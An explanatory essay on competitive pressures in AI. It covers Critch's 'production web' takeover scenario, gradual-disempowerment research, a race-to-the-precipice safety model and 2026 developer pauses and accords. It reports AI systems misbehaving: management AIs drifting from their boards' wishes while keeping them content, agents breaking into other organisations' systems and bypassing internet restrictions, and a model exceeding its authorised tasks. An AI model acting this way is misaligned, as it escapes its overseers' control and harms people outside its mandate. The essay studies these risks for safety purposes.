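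In the first scenario, software starts out recommending more profitable decisions to managers. It works so well that managers let it run their departments, and some companies use it in place of a chief executive. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so they face pressure to automate too.

In Critch's scenario, the most automated companies close deals fastest, and they increasingly trade with each other. Some supply materials, land, buildings and power, and others run factories whose robots can make almost anything. Critch calls this group the production web, and it can operate without input from outside companies. Another program then automates engineering, including improvements to the management software. Within a few years, nearly all the workers have left with generous retirement packages.

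People have little to complain about at this stage, because goods are cheap and plentiful. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow for them, and regulators lose the payment records they need to track the companies. Courts can't do much either, because competition law mainly covers harm to consumers. Even worried board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them content.

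Eventually everyone agrees that the companies are pursuing something other than human welfare. By then people depend on them for basic needs, and the factories are well defended. The companies no longer have to please anyone. They use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until people can't survive.

Critch then changes the details, but the ending stays the same. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, some banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But countries with looser rules attract more of these companies and grow faster, so the stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Critch calls the process common to these versions a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues when somebody drops out and doesn't depend on who carries out which step.

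His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up, and different people may lead at different times. Someone who wants to keep one of them away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere. Similarly, shutting down one company in the production web would let another take over its business, while easing the competitive pressure on all of them might stop the process.

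States can face the same kind of problem. In another of Critch's stories, two countries deter each other with systems that detect attacks and respond with total retaliation. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. The result is the same if human officers make the final decision under orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack.

Competition can also be useful. Critch supports a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield to find good ways of regulating AI through market-like competition, which could keep up with the technology better than a single regulator.

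### Whether aligned firms would do this

In the discussion under Critch's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked why the shareholders end up with nothing. A company whose AI serves its shareholders would also automate, join the same network of trade and produce just as efficiently. It could spend the proceeds on whatever its shareholders wanted, including food and clean water. Competition explains why the companies produce so much, but not why they stop passing the benefits to their shareholders. Christiano concluded that the AIs in the story are misaligned in the ordinary sense.

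Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree, and that boards would knowingly accept less of it. In his scenario, an automated chief executive at first meets its board regularly so the directors can check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to carry on without them, even if it warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but a company that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors. If such an AI makes a million decisions and 99.99% of them match the board's wishes, it still makes 100 decisions that the board would not have wanted.

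Christiano replied that an AI which keeps its board happy day to day while drifting from what the board wants is a central example of misalignment. Their disagreement was partly about terminology, but they also drew different practical conclusions. Christiano thought the easiest remedy was to build AIs that stay faithful without constant checking. Critch wanted more researchers to work on how companies and countries could reach agreements.

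They also disagreed about how much a company gains by ignoring human needs. Christiano estimated that an owner who reinvests 95% of her income while others reinvest 99% would lose about half her share of the economy by the time it had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested, she loses only about a third of her share and becomes nearly 7,000 times richer. An owner who reinvests 50% keeps about 1% of her original share but still becomes about 100 times richer. Companies can therefore afford to care for people, unless the fastest-growing ones can use their size to take land and water from everyone else.

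Critch feared that companies interested only in growth would coordinate more easily than people could, because "produce more" is a simpler goal to bargain over than everything humans value. Christiano saw no reason to expect this. He argued that an American manufacturer that gave its inventions to Chinese rivals for free would fall behind one that sold them.

Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussion, thought a few governments could stop the process. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan then produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, out of about $130 trillion worldwide. He argued that these governments would have the motive and the power to force a slowdown if honest AI advisers told them that everyone was about to die. Critch replied that the change might be too gradual to bring the leaders together. He saw at least a 10% chance that rival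 cultures would give up control step by step until humanity died out this century, and at most a 3% chance of a takeover by one dominant power.

Christiano's objection seems right about the ending. AIs faithful to their owners would not let them suffocate, and would tell them what was coming if they asked. The story as Critch tells it therefore works only if the AIs are at least somewhat misaligned and companies and governments fail to agree to monitor them more closely.

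A failure to agree is enough to cause a milder disaster. Even if every AI serves its company's shareholders perfectly, people without shares can end up like the villagers downstream from the paint factories. They would have to rely on governments, which also compete with each other.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over economies, states and cultures without any AI trying to seize power. These institutions serve people today partly because people vote, choose what to buy, and supply the work and thought that the institutions depend on. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

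Suppose a government collects $100 in taxes, of which $60 comes from wages. A disease that keeps a third of workers at home would cost it $20, so it would gain by spending up to $20 to prevent it, even if it cared nothing for the patients. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and wages supplied only $3, the same disease would cost the government $1. The patients would then depend on its goodwill or on their votes.

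Kulveit and colleagues point out that states that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who may refuse his orders. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can act more independently of them. AI could replace both taxpayers and soldiers, and a government with good enough surveillance could stop protests before they began.

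Competition pushes companies to replace people with AI, because companies that insist on human oversight decide more slowly. Employers must also follow labour laws and pay contributions for human workers, but not for AI. If people earn less as a result, they can spend less, and companies have less reason to make what they want. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

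Expecting AI to replace human workers can speed up that replacement. If students expect AI to do all translation, fewer of them will learn languages. Companies may then have to use AI because good human translators have become rare.

Culture has also needed people to sustain it, so beliefs that badly damaged the communities holding them tended to disappear along with those communities. If AIs can write, spread and read the material that keeps a belief going, the belief can survive without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted its conversations online, later models learned from them, and even models from other companies could easily imitate it. Sydney did little harm, but it showed that a pattern can spread because machines reproduce it well.

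Firms and states may not correct each other. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if a state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them. The companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the state, and a state that held back from deploying AI might fall behind its rivals economically or militarily.

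In the milder outcome, people are rich but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford necessities even though the economy looks prosperous.

### Who would lose power, and who might resist

The essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human unless AIs gain property of their own. Governments could tax anything AIs earned. The people who run the leading states and AI companies would have little reason to keep competing to the point of losing control themselves. If alignment had been solved, truthful AIs could warn these leaders, who would be few enough to make a deal with each other.

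The essay therefore predicts that power will become concentrated in a small group of humans. It estimates that, if alignment is solved, all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by misaligned AI. But whether a few humans remain in charge may not matter much to someone without shares or political influence.

The essay also constructs a better case for the view it criticises. In this scenario, about 20 companies and several blocs of countries compete, and their AIs don't seek power but use most resources for worthless purposes of their own. People who object deploy fewer AIs and lose influence, while people who profit adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. Countries can't agree to stop because each would have to let its rivals' AIs inspect its training data and code, and none trusts those AIs with its secrets.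 The essay treats this scenario as coherent but such a large cultural change as unlikely.

A gradual improvement in AI can have sudden effects. This weakens one of the essay's reasons for treating a slow decline as less worrying than a coup, which is that a slow decline would leave time to respond. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy in which companies employ people, machines or both. The human share falls smoothly where companies mix the two, but where some companies use only people and others only machines, a small improvement in AI can wipe out all the human-only companies. For example, if a human-only company makes a chair for $100, a machine-only rival can take every customer once its cost falls from $101 to $99.

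People may also face this competition before AIs can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that workers will first have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If such teams are more efficient but let the AI shape their judgements, they could win business while their work drifts away from human values. A newspaper that worked this way might publish more articles than its rivals, but with opinions that none of its journalists would have reached alone.

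*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the decline starts in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It cites social media algorithms as evidence that machines can already shift politics. The decline could also start in the economy and then spread to culture, since companies often change how they work to save money long before anyone's values change.

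In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that these scenarios leave out opposition. Kulveit and colleagues describe many processes that reinforce each other but none that counteract them, although people have often resisted technologies or changed how they used them. Jedlička expects that the prospect of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the AI arrives.

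Such resistance would probably work best early. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers, and conscripts may refuse to fire on their neighbours. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about what gives people influence, the same protest would achieve less after machines had taken over the work and the weapons. Resistance might still prevent that.

*Position* (2026) recommends taxing AI before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. It compares a state that lives on AI revenue to oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That describes Saudi Arabia and Oman poorly, because their governments have spent much of their oil money on citizens while giving them little political power. Norway was a strong democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one while saving much of the revenue in a public fund.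 Income that doesn't depend on citizens' work therefore seems less dangerous when citizens already control the state that receives it.

### A race in which safety costs time

Companies that develop AI may face the greatest pressure to take risks, especially if they expect the first to succeed to gain a lasting advantage. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

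Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.7 and team B has 0.5, and both know this. If A takes every precaution, B can win with a safety level just below 0.8. To stay ahead, A must lower its own safety until B would rather let it win. B can overtake A only with a safety level below s − 0.2, where s is A's level, so B gives up if

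(1 − e)s ≥ s − 0.2, which means s ≤ 0.2/e

The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 0.5, A chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If e is 1, the chance is 80%, and if e is 0.2 or less, A can take every precaution and still win. B never wins in this example, but A takes more risks because B is close behind.

Now a third team with a capability of 0.65 joins. A's lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05, and with an e of 0.5 its safety level drops to 0.1. The chance of disaster rises from 60% to 90%.

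For teams whose capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the model gives these average chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk. Knowledge of where teams stand in the race raises it too, which *Racing to the precipice* describes as surprising. If a team doesn't know where it stands, taking another precaution only slightly lowers its chance of winning, but if it knows a rival is just behind, the same precaution can lose it the race. The risk is lower when skill varies more between teams, because the leader is then usually further ahead. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities that everybody knows, the risk is 67% when capabilities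 range from 0 to 1 and 23% when they range from 0 to 4.

The model leaves out agreements and assumes that safety work only slows teams down. A commenter in *ai arms race*, an online discussion of the model, objects that an AI needs some safety to work in the real world. For example, customers won't buy an AI accountant that deletes their accounts. Competition can improve this kind of safety, though not necessarily precautions against rare disasters.

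The discussion also considers adding a government regulator to the model. If the law required a safety level of at least 0.5 from both A and B, B could overtake A only if A's level were above 0.7. With an e of 0.5, A could choose 0.7 instead of 0.4, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 30%. The minimum makes A safer than the law requires, because A no longer has to fear that B will cut its precautions below 0.5. This works only if the regulator can measure safety and enforce the minimum on both teams.

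### How far developers held back in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in the race model behaves similarly, taking only as much care as its lead allows. A company that pauses alone may achieve little if a less careful rival then passes it. But if every developer adopted this policy and several were about equally advanced, none of them would pause.

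Developers did pause some of their work that summer after their own agents broke into other organisations' systems, as in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

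These pauses show that competition doesn't rule out restraint, but they were short and covered only part of the companies' work. The danger was also unusually visible, and both companies could expect lawsuits and lost customers after another incident. They might not have paused over a risk that had not yet caused an incident, or one that fell on people who could not sue.

In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks, as Reuters reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. A developer may therefore hold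 back a product while rivals are selling theirs, though releasing a model that exceeds its instructions could also have hurt the company commercially.

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, a step it could take without falling far behind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own.

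An agreement to slow down can hold, as a price cartel can, if cheating would lose a member more in later periods than it gains at once. The fishing companies, for example, could keep to a limit if any breach ended the agreement for good. Cheating would bring a company $700 once and cost it $2,000 in every later period, so a discount factor above about 0.26 would be enough to deter it. An agreement among AI developers would be harder to sustain if one of them expected to win the whole race by cheating, because the others could not punish it afterwards. Competition law is another obstacle, which Critch mentions as one reason boards might fail to reach a bargain.

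Evaluators inside the companies could help by revealing breaches early. According to the race model, confirming that each company was taking the agreed precautions would give the others less reason to cut their own, but revealing how close each company was to a breakthrough could make the race more dangerous.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Adopting the same measures together is better than each company acting alone, because none of the six gives the others an advantage by complying. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Auditors can report that a company is taking too many risks, but the company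 may still think those risks are worth taking if its rivals are making progress. All six signatories are American, so they would still worry about Chinese developers even if they all complied fully.
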